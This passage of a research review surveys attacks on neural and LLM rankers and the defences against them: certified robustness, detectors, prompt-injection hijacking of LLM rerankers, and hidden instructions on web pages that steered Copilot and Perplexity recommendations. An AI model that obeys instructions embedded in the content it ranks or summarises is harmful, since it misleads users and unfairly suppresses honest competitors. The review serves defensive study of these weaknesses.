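CertDR replaces the vote with an average. It makes random copies of each document by swapping words for near-synonyms, scores each copy between 0 and 1, and ranks the documents by their average scores, written f̄. If an author changes a word, the new word has its own set of near-synonyms, which partly overlaps with the old set. Suppose three words change and each overlap is 90%. The original and altered documents then share 0.9³, or 73%, of their random copies. Only the other 27% can score differently, so the average can rise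 by at most 0.27. Wu and colleagues call this limit o_d, and they certify a list if

f̄(q, d_K) − f̄(q, d_K+1) > the largest o_d among all documents below position K

Suppose K = 10, the largest o_d is 0.27, and the average scores are 0.70 in tenth place and 0.40 in eleventh. The gap of 0.30 is larger than 0.27, so the guarantee holds. Documents further down start with lower scores and need no separate check. Even if every author outside the top ten edits at once, each edited document stays below the one in tenth place. The guarantee doesn't cover edits to the top ten documents or changes in their order.

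Real texts seldom meet this condition because it multiplies together the overlaps of all the words that can change. For a passage of 58 words, the MS MARCO average, a score gap of 0.30 is enough only if the overlaps average about 99.4%. Words without synonyms count as 100%, which raises the average. The table shows the share of 200 queries for which Wu and colleagues could certify the list.

| K | BM25, full documents | BERT, full documents | BM25, passages | BERT, passages |
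|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 15.5% | 12.5% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 13.0% | 4.5% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 3.0% |

CertDR certified the first ten results of BERT's full-document ranking for six of 200 queries. Wu and colleagues conclude that BERT is generally more robust than the other rankers they tested. However, o_d depends only on the words, while the score gap depends on how widely a ranker spreads its scores between 0 and 1. A ranker that produces the same order with a narrower range of scores therefore gets fewer certificates. Rescaling had the same misleading effect on the stability of linear rankers.

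Smoothing substantially reduced ranking quality. The BERT reranker's MRR@10 on full documents fell by 18%, from 0.4428 to 0.3635. Without extra training on randomly altered documents, it fell to 0.2259. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 randomly altered copies to estimate each of the two scores they compared, and accepted a certificate at 95% confidence. Ranking 100 candidates with the same number of copies each would take 100,000 score calculations instead of 100.

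They also ran PRADA against the smoothed ranker, where it raised 40.0% of the full documents it targeted, compared with 96.7% for the undefended ranker and 57.0% for one trained with random synonym changes. But the 40.0% covers only the queries with a certified list at K = 10 (six, according to the table), while the other two figures cover all queries. These documents could rise without breaking the guarantee as long as they stayed out of the top ten.

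### RobustMask and arbitrary word changes

CertDR assumes that the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and allows the attacker to replace a limited number of words with any others. It hides a random selection of words in each copy of a document. This suits BERT, which was trained partly to predict hidden words.

Suppose a text has T words, each copy leaves k of them visible, and the attacker changes R. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is

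Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The remaining copies look the same before and after the attack. As scores lie between 0 and 1, the average can rise by at most Δ. If a text has ten words and the defence hides six, a single changed word shows up in 40% of copies. If it hides nine, the figure is 10%. Hiding more words strengthens the guarantee but gives the ranker less to read.

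Liu and colleagues report that RobustMask certifies the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. These figures aren't directly comparable because the two guarantees cover different edits. CertDR's guarantee holds even if every word is replaced with a listed synonym, while RobustMask's covers replacement with any word, including a query word, but only up to a certain number of replacements.

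The printed proof also has a problem. It gives the limit as α·β·Δ instead of Δ, where α is 1/C(T, k) and β is the average score of the copies that show a changed word. Including β is reasonable, but α should not be there. Suppose a text has ten words, each copy shows one, and the attacker changes one. If the ranker gives 1 to the copy with the changed word and 0 to every other copy, the average rises from 0 to 0.1, but the printed limit is 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

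For a passage of 58 words with six visible, α is about one in 40 million, so almost any score gap would pass the test. The published algorithm contains the same factor. The reported share of 58% is far below the value expected from the formula, so the experiments may have included another condition. Liu and colleagues also estimate β from randomly placed changes, while an attacker would choose the worst ones. Setting β to 1, as earlier work on images did, would be safe. The certified shares are weak evidence until someone recalculates them.

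The tests against actual attacks don't depend on this formula. Liu and colleagues ran four attacks on queries from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, changing at most 5% of the text. Among these, query stuffing puts the query at the start of the document, Collision adds unrelated text that the ranker wrongly scores as relevant, and PAT adds a few trigger words. The table shows the success rates for reaching the top ten. The paper's caption labels them defence success rates, but its discussion treats them as attack success rates, and only that reading makes sense.

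| BERT ranker | Query stuffing | Collision | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| Adversarial training on PAT | 57.1% | 43.9% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| RobustMask, 30% hidden | 64.3% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 38.1% |
| RobustMask, 60% hidden | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| RobustMask, 90% hidden | 11.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 23.8% |

RobustMask worked best against every attack when it hid 90% of the words. When it hid 30% or 60%, it did slightly worse against PRADA than a model adversarially trained on a different attack. The track has only 43 judged queries, so differences of a few points mean little.

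On unaltered MS MARCO lists, masking barely reduced ranking quality. MRR@10 was 0.343 without it, 0.340 with 30% of words hidden and 0.341 with 60%, compared with 0.319 for CertDR on the same ranker. The table with these results stops at 60%, although the defence was strongest at 90%. The missing results matter especially for BGE, a widely used embedding model, because hiding 90% of the words kept every attacked document out of its top ten. With only a tenth of each text visible, a ranker may resist attacks partly because the text has little effect on its rankings. RobustMask also needs fewer copies of each document than CertDR. Its results were similar with 50, 100 and 200 copies, so ranking 100 candidates would take at least 5,000 calculations.

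### Detecting altered documents

A detector leaves the ranker unchanged and removes suspicious documents before they reach it, as spam filters did for earlier search engines. *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARA, a dataset for testing this approach. It contains about 164,000 MS MARCO passages altered using PRADA, PAT and IDEM, each paired with its original. IDEM inserts a sentence linking the passage to the query.

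Their most accurate detectors were language models trained on these pairs. The table shows the accuracy of one that is based on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and takes only the document as input. Half of the test documents are altered, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Training attacks | Tested on PRADA | Tested on PAT | Tested on IDEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 99.8% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
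| PAT | 55.6% | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| IDEM | 49.7% | 54.6% | 96.9% |
| All three | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.1% |

The detector was nearly perfect on attacks it was trained on and close to chance on most others. After training on PRADA, it flagged none of IDEM's 3,472 test documents. A grammar classifier trained without any altered passages was more consistent, with an overall accuracy of 71% to 73% whichever attack Chen and colleagues used to set its threshold.

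Accuracy on pairs is a poor measure of how a detector affects search results, where nearly all documents are unaltered. Chen and colleagues therefore also ran the detectors on lists of up to 1,000 BM25 candidates, with at most three altered documents in each. Castillo and Davison had rarely found similar tests in research on web spam. The RoBERTa detectors in this test were trained on all three attacks and discarded a document only if they classified it as altered with at least 99% confidence.

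| Filter | MRR@10 | Relevant documents discarded per query |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 0.392 | – |
| Attack, no filter | 0.360 | – |
| RoBERTa, document only | 0.385 | 0.02 |
| RoBERTa, document and query | 0.356 | 0.10 |
| Grammar classifier | 0.304 | 0.26 |
| Perplexity | 0.273 | 0.31 |
| Term-spam detector | 0.122 | 0.74 |

Only the detector given the document alone improved the attacked lists, recovering about four fifths of the lost MRR. The grammar classifier flagged 26% of unaltered documents, or about 260 in a list of 1,000, while catching at most three altered ones. With thresholds chosen to protect MRR, the last three filters discarded almost nothing and did not undo the attack's damage.

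Giving the RoBERTa detector the query raised its accuracy on pairs from 98.0% to 99.4%, but filtering with it made the ranked lists worse than using no filter. Altered documents tend to look highly relevant to the query, so the detector had partly learned to recognise relevance and discarded good answers. E-mail spam filters don't have this problem in the same form, because looking like a good answer to someone's question is not a sign of spam.

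### Attackers who know the defence

Tests of classifier defences often include an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and tries to get around it. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) tests detectors for image classifiers this way. The attacker treats the classifier and detector as one model with an extra label, "detected", and searches for an image that gets a wrong label other than "detected". On one network, this let 16.5% of 1,700 previously detected attacks evade the detector, and 25.7% evade an older one.

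The reported tests of PIAT, CertDR, RobustMask and the DARA detectors used attacks older than the defences. PRADA is partly adaptive because it tests each synonym on the target ranker, but it is not designed to avoid a detector. Carlini's account of failed classifier defences is a reason to treat the success rates above as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

These defences could be tested more strongly without new theory. An attacker facing a DARA detector could train a copy of it on the public dataset and reject any synonym that the copy flags. Against RobustMask, an attacker could spread query words through the text so that most of the randomly masked versions contain at least one. A valid certificate would withstand any such adaptation within its limits, but an attacker could make edits outside those limits. For example, CertDR's guarantee doesn't cover inserting a new sentence,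 which EMPRA and IDEM both do.

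## Language models as rankers and tests of live search systems, 2023–2026

CertDR and RobustMask can only guarantee a result if the ranker scores each document separately. From about 2023, researchers increasingly built rerankers that instead put a query and several documents into the prompt of a large language model, which picks the document that best answers the query. Search assistants such as Perplexity also use language models to choose among web pages. A page's author can therefore affect the result in a new way, by writing text that the model treats as an instruction.

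### Four ways to rank with a language model

In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish four methods:

- In pointwise ranking, the model judges one document at a time. This often requires the probabilities behind the model's answer, which some commercial services do not reveal.
- In pairwise ranking, the model sees two documents and picks the more relevant one. The five pages on rice from the earlier example form 10 pairs, but 100 candidates form 4,950, so the method is slow.
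- In setwise ranking, the model picks the best of a small set, for example four documents. A sorting algorithm repeats this with different sets until it has an order.
- In listwise ranking, the model sees the whole list and writes out a new order. If it doesn't keep to the required format, the output is useless.

A pointwise ranker computes f(q, d) from the query and one document, as most BERT rerankers do. When n documents share a prompt, the judgement of each one can depend on all the others:

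s(dᵢ) = f(q, dᵢ; d₁, …, dₙ)

Under a pointwise ranker, an edit to page E can move E past A and B, but it can't change which of A and B comes first. When a language model ranks the pages together in one prompt, the edit can also change the order of A and B, because the model processes E's text when it compares them. Pairwise ranking has a weaker form of this problem. Suppose the system orders pages by how many comparisons they win, and A and B have three wins each. If an edit lets E beat A but not B, A drops to two wins and falls behind B.

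The earlier CertDR certificate assumes that editing a document below the top ten doesn't change the tenth document's score. When documents share a prompt, the edit could lower that score, so the certificate would no longer guarantee anything.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its instructions and the documents as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in a document. In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of injection against rankers. Objective hijacking replaces the relevance comparison with a simpler task whose answer is the attacker's document. Criteria hijacking keeps the comparison but redefines relevance so that the attacker's document wins. Only objective hijacking requires the attacker to know the ranking method, because it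 has to fit the ranker's output format.

Both attacks are much cheaper than PRADA, because the attacker writes a few sentences once and can add them to any page.

Qian and colleagues took queries and passages from TREC's Deep Learning track and ran the ranker on unaltered pairs or sets of four passages. They then added the injection to a passage that the ranker had not put first and ran the ranker again. The attack succeeded if that passage now came first.

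Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with more models, using 4,096 comparisons for each combination of model, method and attack. The table gives the attacks' success rates on the 2019 queries, with the injection at the end of the passage. It leaves out objective hijacking of listwise rankers, because an error in the original wording made those results hard to compare with the rest.

| Model | Pairwise, objective | Pairwise, criteria | Setwise, objective | Setwise, criteria | Listwise, criteria |
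|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 73.0% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 70.9% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4.4% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 5.3% | no valid output |

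The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Both studies conclude that larger and more capable models are generally easier to hijack. The pattern is clearest for criteria hijacking, perhaps because the model has to interpret and apply a new definition of relevance. But pairwise criteria hijacking succeeded 75% of the time against the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, far more often than against the models with 1.7 and 8 billion.

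Some small models may resist attacks only because they are poor at following any instruction. Attacks on Gemma-3-1B had an average success rate of about 8%, but the model's rankings were worse than those of keyword search, and Yin and colleagues report that it failed to produce valid output.

That explanation doesn't fit Flan-T5, which ranked well and still resisted almost every attack. A harmless addition would also reverse some close decisions, so part of its 3% to 6% may have nothing to do with the injection. Flan-T5 has a separate encoder that processes the whole prompt in both directions before the model generates any output, while the other models process text from left to right. Yin and colleagues think this makes Flan-T5 less sensitive to instructions near the end of a prompt. But Flan-T5 was also trained differently, and it could not produce a valid list in listwise ranking without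 an attack, so it may just be less likely to follow unfamiliar instructions. Tests of one model family, with at most 3 billion parameters, cannot separate these explanations.

An injection's success also depends on its position in the passage. In tests by Qian and colleagues, pairwise criteria hijacking of Qwen3-32B succeeded 95% of the time with the text at the end of the passage and 59% with it at the beginning. These results don't fully support their description of the weakness as independent of position. Yin and colleagues found almost the same difference, 95% against 58%. In setwise ranking, injections usually worked better at the end, whereas BERT rerankers had been most sensitive to the beginning of a document.

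The repeat experiment closely matched the original in most cases, but the success rate of setwise criteria hijacking on Qwen3-8B was 62% in the first study and 84% in the second. Yin and colleagues suspect that small differences in software and settings caused the difference, which is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from a gap of ten or twenty points between two models.

### From single comparisons to a full ranking

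A high success rate in sets of four passages doesn't guarantee a high position in a long list, because an attacked page may have to win several comparisons in a row. If it needs four wins and has a 90% chance each time, it succeeds 66% of the time. At 99.8% per comparison, it succeeds more than 99% of the time.

Yin and colleagues therefore also tested a complete pipeline. BM25 selected 100 candidates for each query, and a language model reordered them by setwise ranking. The researchers added the injection to every candidate with a relevance judgement of 0. The table shows NDCG@10, which was 0.506 for BM25 alone.

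| Model | No attack | Objective, at start | Objective, at end | Criteria, at start | Criteria, at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.622 | 0.292 | 0.179 | 0.473 | 0.252 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.746 | 0.247 | 0.140 | 0.204 | 0.180 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.720 | 0.269 | 0.090 | 0.161 | 0.172 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.297 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 0.098 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.695 | 0.699 | 0.691 | 0.714 | 0.693 |

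Every model in the table except Flan-T5 did worse under attack than the keyword search whose results it was supposed to improve. Larger models also lost more NDCG, partly because better rankers start with higher scores, but the pattern mostly holds when each loss is divided by the original score. Averaged over the four attacks, Gemma-3 lost 40% of its NDCG with 4 billion parameters and 76% with 27 billion. Qwen3 lost 52% with 1.7 billion, 74% with 14 billion and 66% with 32 billion.

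These losses come from an attack that is very unlikely to happen, because the attacker would have to know which candidates were irrelevant and edit all of them. Yin and colleagues themselves call these conditions unrealistic. A website owner usually controls one page. If a list has ten equally relevant documents at the top and one injected page takes first place, NDCG@10 falls only from 1 to 0.78, even though the attacker has got the result they wanted.

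Qian and colleagues ran a small test closer to web search. They took ten queries on popular topics, collected the top ten Google results for each, and added an injection to the page that the language model had ranked last. Across eleven wordings of the pairwise ranking prompt, the average shift in position, out of a possible nine places, was between 2.1 and 4.7 for Llama-3-8B and between 0.8 and 2.3 for Llama-3-70B.

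The attack was much weaker on whole web pages, and the larger model was more robust, contrary to the main finding. Page length may explain the weaker effect, since Yin and colleagues found higher success rates on collections with short texts, where the injected sentences make up more of the document. The comparison between the two models is shaky because the larger model's averages are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that they cover eight queries, while the smaller model's averages fit ten.

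Neither study tested a defence. Qian and colleagues suggest training models on examples of the attack, giving trusted instructions a separate channel, and screening documents for signs of manipulation. Screening might catch these injections quite easily, since ordinary web pages seldom contain instructions to a ranking program. The next question is whether an attacker can succeed without them.

### Promotional text without instructions

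In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to promote products with text that reads like part of a normal description. A language model ranked lists of books, cameras or coffee machines. The attack, Rank Anything First (RAF), adds up to 30 tokens to one description and, unlike the injections above, needs access to a language model's parameters.

RAF chooses one token at a time by trying to reduce

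L = w_tar · L_tar + w_read · L_read

L_tar falls as the model becomes more likely to name the attacker's product first. L_read falls as the new token becomes a more natural continuation of the text. For each position, the method uses gradients to select 512 promising tokens, calculates both losses exactly for each of them, and draws one at random with a preference for low values of L. The weight on readability also changes from token to token:

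w_read = β · (H_max − H) / H_max

H measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, and H_max is the largest value H can take. When only one continuation sounds natural, H is low and the attack gives readability more weight. When many sound natural, the attack has more freedom to pick a token that promotes the product.

Xing and colleagues compared RAF with two earlier attacks, StealthRank and Strategic Text Sequences (STS). The table gives the average position of the attacked camera, where 1 is best. The second column of results uses text that RAF optimised on Llama-3.1-8B.

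| Reranker | RAF, optimised on this model | RAF, optimised on Llama | StealthRank | STS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.37 | 3.37 | 5.20 | 6.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.54 | 3.49 | 4.37 | 5.61 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.82 | 3.92 | 6.10 | 6.52 |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.03 | 3.32 | 4.96 | 6.91 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 5.76 | – | – |

Xing and colleagues calculated, rather than measured, an expected average of 5.5 without an attack. By that standard, STS didn't help the product on any of the four open models. Earlier tests of STS and StealthRank always put the attacked product last in the prompt, while Xing and colleagues shuffled the order. Some of the success in those tests may therefore have come from the product's place in the prompt.

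RAF clearly worked on the four smaller models, but there is no good evidence that it worked on GPT-5.1, the most recent model in these three studies. Its average there was 5.76, slightly worse than the calculated 5.5. When Xing and colleagues used RAF to add fluent text without trying to promote the product, the average on Llama was about the same, at 5.81. They call the effect on GPT-5.1 partial and don't claim that RAF reliably beats closed models, but their table doesn't support even a partial effect. The averages are also noisy, since text written for Llama did better on Vicuna than text written for Vicuna.

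A ranker that follows a hidden instruction has made a mistake, because the instruction never makes the page more relevant. The promotional text that RAF adds is a less clear case, because it can contain relevant claims. One addition said a book had won a major literary prize, which would be a fair reason to recommend the book if it were true, but a ranker given only the description cannot check the claim.

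RAF sometimes added nearly the same phrases to different products, such as a mention of a stainless steel body for two coffee machines. One such phrase looks harmless, but a shop that compared all its listings could notice the repetition.

### What keeps outsiders from testing live systems

All the experiments so far used models and lists that the researchers controlled, but a commercial search engine is harder to test. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) attributes the lack of such work partly to private query logs and the difficulty of replicating the changing web in a laboratory. It adds that developing manipulative techniques is unethical and can harm search results in the short term. Kurland and Tennenholtz later also cited private query logs as an obstacle.

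Developers also silently update many influential language models and surround them with filters and other processing, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. A tester may therefore not know which version produced an answer or which part of the system stopped an attack. A manipulated page missing from the results is evidence about the reranker only if the reranker put it too low to appear. The search engine may instead not have indexed the page yet, the first-stage retriever may have missed it, or a filter may have removed it.

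When a search system has several stages, an attack's overall success rate also understates the weakness it exploits. Suppose a page has a 5% chance of reaching the ten results that a language model sees, and an injection then works 60% of the time. The whole attack succeeds 3% of the time, so an outsider who ran it 50 times would expect one or two successes, far too few to compare two search engines.

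The secrecy of live search systems is a smaller obstacle when testers change the query, because they need only the public search box. To change a document, they have to publish it and wait for the search engine to index it. This difference may be why early attacks on live services, such as those on Google Images and Bing Visual Search, targeted image search, where the query can be a picture.

### A retailer's own search logs

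People inside a company can avoid most of these problems. In *Towards Robustness Analysis of E-Commerce Ranking System*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied an unnamed leading online retailer. Five of the six researchers worked at Amazon. They defined robustness as giving the same ranking for two queries with the same meaning, so their study did not involve attacking the system.

The researchers built more than 26 million pairs of real queries that contained the same words after a program had removed differences such as word order and plurals. In a survey of 50 shoppers, 80% judged 80% of the pairs they saw to have the same meaning. For each pair, the researchers compared the two lists of top 20 products using their own measure, which gives more weight to high positions and penalises products that appear in only one list. It runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no products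 in common.

The lists often differed greatly. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, 57.7% scored above 0.8 and 0.5% scored below 0.2. Two queries for a purple dress for women differed only in the word "for", but their first three results had no product in common. Plurals, abbreviations, punctuation and the spacing in "24 x 20" could also change the results. Consistency barely changed between April and August 2023.

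A shop may stock hundreds of suitable purple dresses, and two different selections can be equally good. Wang and colleagues say that the differences are not errors. Their measure uses no relevance judgements, so it can't distinguish a harmless difference from a bad result. It still shows that small changes in wording had large effects in a deployed system. Typing errors similarly hurt BM25 and BERT rankers in the 2021 comparison.

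They also tried possible remedies. Averaging each product's position over five months reduced the share of pairs above 0.8 from 57.7% to 47.1%. Two larger ranking models the company had developed were much more consistent than the one in use, but would cost more to run, and a shop needs results within milliseconds.

The paper gives a rare but limited look inside a commercial ranker. Wang and colleagues call it the first systematic study of robustness in such a system, and write that legal constraints kept them from describing the features the ranker uses. Zhou and colleagues had trained a defended image ranker in 2020, and CertDR had provided certificates in 2022. Researchers close to a major commercial system were apparently unaware of this work, since Wang and colleagues state that nobody had explored certified robustness or adversarial training for ranking systems.

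It is hard to tell how much other companies publish. Yin et al., Qian et al. and Xing et al. all discuss the risk to commercial services, but none cites a figure that a search or AI company has released on how well its own rankings resist attack. Companies may run such tests and keep the results private.

### Recommendations from search assistants

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested live systems from outside in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. They created 50 web pages about fictitious cameras, books and news sites, and asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity for recommendations. Some pages contained instructions to the assistant in tiny white text that a visitor wouldn't see. Because new pages rank poorly in ordinary search, the researchers told the assistants to look at the website hosting the test pages. This kept the fake products out of other people's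 results, but it also meant the pages didn't have to compete for a place in the search results.

Given two similar fictitious cameras, Copilot recommended the one with hidden instructions 2.5 times as often as the other. Without the attack, it had always recommended both, so the attack worked entirely by reducing recommendations of the other camera, whose page hadn't changed. When fictitious cameras competed with real ones from established brands, the attack raised the fictitious cameras' recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, compared with 57.9% for the real cameras.

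A page could also affect how Copilot treated two other pages. Nestaas and colleagues put instructions on one site telling Copilot to cite a particular fictitious newspaper and ignore the rest. This worked at most 25% of the time, and best when the page with the instructions came last in the search results. In 80% of the successful cases, Copilot did not mention that page, so the user saw no sign of its influence. In an ordinary search engine, a site owner who wants to harm a competitor has few options beyond outranking it.

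If an attack benefits one seller, competitors will copy it. With four products to choose from, each seller gained by adding instructions, whatever the others did. But when several did so, all of them received fewer recommendations than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, tested through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks. The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. As in Ben Basat and colleagues' game between authors, individual incentives lead to a worse result overall.

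Nestaas and colleagues also tried a more natural search. They added a footnote to their research group's GitHub page saying the page was the only reliable source about the group. The page already ranked highly, so the assistants found it without being told where to look. Both repeated the claim and often failed to cite the group's main website, which was the top search result. This is better evidence of what could happen in practice than the camera tests, although it covers only one topic with little competition.

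A possible defence is to process each page separately and combine the answers by majority vote, to limit any one page's influence. Nestaas and colleagues think this could work for simple facts, such as who holds an office, because most sources should agree. How to apply it to product choices is less clear, because each seller's page recommends something different. Pointwise ranking would stop one page from changing the judgement of another, but a page could still use an injection to raise its own score.

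Some of the attacks contained no instruction and only matched the page's wording closely to the user's request, which made the assistant more likely to favour the page. Conventional search engine optimisation encourages such matching, so a defence that blocked all such text would also punish honest sellers. Nestaas and colleagues reported their results to the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft acknowledged the problem and said it was building further protections.

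### The hot dog test of 2026

The best-documented case of 2026 required no technical skill. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) recounts how, in February, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website about which technology reporters were best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first and cited a championship that did not exist. According to his account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Google's Gemini app, the AI answers at the top of Google Search, and ChatGPT were repeating the claim in less than 24 hours, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

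The speed suggests that the systems found the article through web search rather than learning it in training, despite the title of the Schneier post. It is also unclear whether any ranker made a mistake. Hardly anyone else had written about hot-dog-eating technology reporters, so Germain's page may well have been the most relevant one available. The systems failed by treating an unsupported claim on one person's website as fact. A test of ranking would need good pages on the same topic competing with the false one.

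Commercial examples are closer to such a test. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said that a company had listed itself on its own website as the best option, followed by ten competitors, and that ChatGPT repeated the list. Futurism reports a demonstration by Harpreet Chatha, a search optimisation consultant, in which Google's AI results for hair transplant clinics in Turkey drew on press releases from paid distribution services, although other pages about such clinics certainly exist. Neither example shows what the systems would have recommended otherwise, so one can't calculate a success rate.

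Gizmodo could not reproduce the original result when it asked the same kind of question after the BBC report. Google answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating, and ChatGPT no longer credited Germain. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google fixed the general weakness, blocked this one claim, or found the many news articles about the hoax.

Secrecy therefore explains quite well why there are so few reliable measurements of deployed rankers, but not why researchers were slow to test rankers in general. They could have attacked public ranking methods in a laboratory, as classifier researchers did with published models.

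### Harder problems than classification?

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial research as a whole has moved away from the conditions that made classifiers comparatively easy to study. An attack on an image classifier has a clear goal, a limit on pixel changes and a simple measure of success, yet a decade of work has not solved even this problem. They argue that language models have made attacks harder to define, defences harder to build, and both harder to evaluate. Their main example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content. People disagree about what counts as harmful, attackers can use any prompt, and researchers often rely on another language model as the judge, which can be wrong or open to attack.

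The first of these difficulties is less severe for rankings, because no judge is needed to see whether a document moved from position 40 to position 3. Rando and colleagues accept that the goal of a prompt injection is often similarly clear. But in ranking it is unclear whether the document deserved to move, a problem that ranking researchers had long before language models.

Image researchers limit how much an attack can change an image because a large enough change really does turn a cat into a dog. Jailbreak research has no natural limit, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt was. Ordinary edits to a web page need a limit, since enough new text can make the page relevant, but researchers haven't agreed on one. Injected instructions are easier to evaluate in this respect because, as with jailbreaks, no limit is needed. A ranker should ignore them at any length, so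 a tester can count every promotion they cause as an error as long as the rest of the page stays the same.

Rando and colleagues also observe that people often find stronger attacks on language models by hand than algorithms do. The ranking studies are consistent with this, since the handwritten injections nearly always worked on GPT-4.1-mini, while RAF's optimised text had no visible effect on GPT-5.1. The comparison is rough, though, because the models differ and RAF had to produce text that looked natural.

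The argument about evaluation applies most clearly to search assistants, as the hot dog test shows, and less to language models that anyone can download. Yin and colleagues, for example, were able to rerun an earlier team's attacks on the same models and queries. They found an error in one attack and corrected it with that team's help.

Rando and colleagues recommend separating research that demonstrates a real danger from research on small, precisely defined problems where progress is measurable. Nestaas and colleagues' work on Copilot is the first kind. A benchmark with a fixed list of documents and a downloadable model could support the second, but it would still need realistic candidate documents and only one or a few attacked pages per query. The experiments that attacked every irrelevant document did not meet these conditions.
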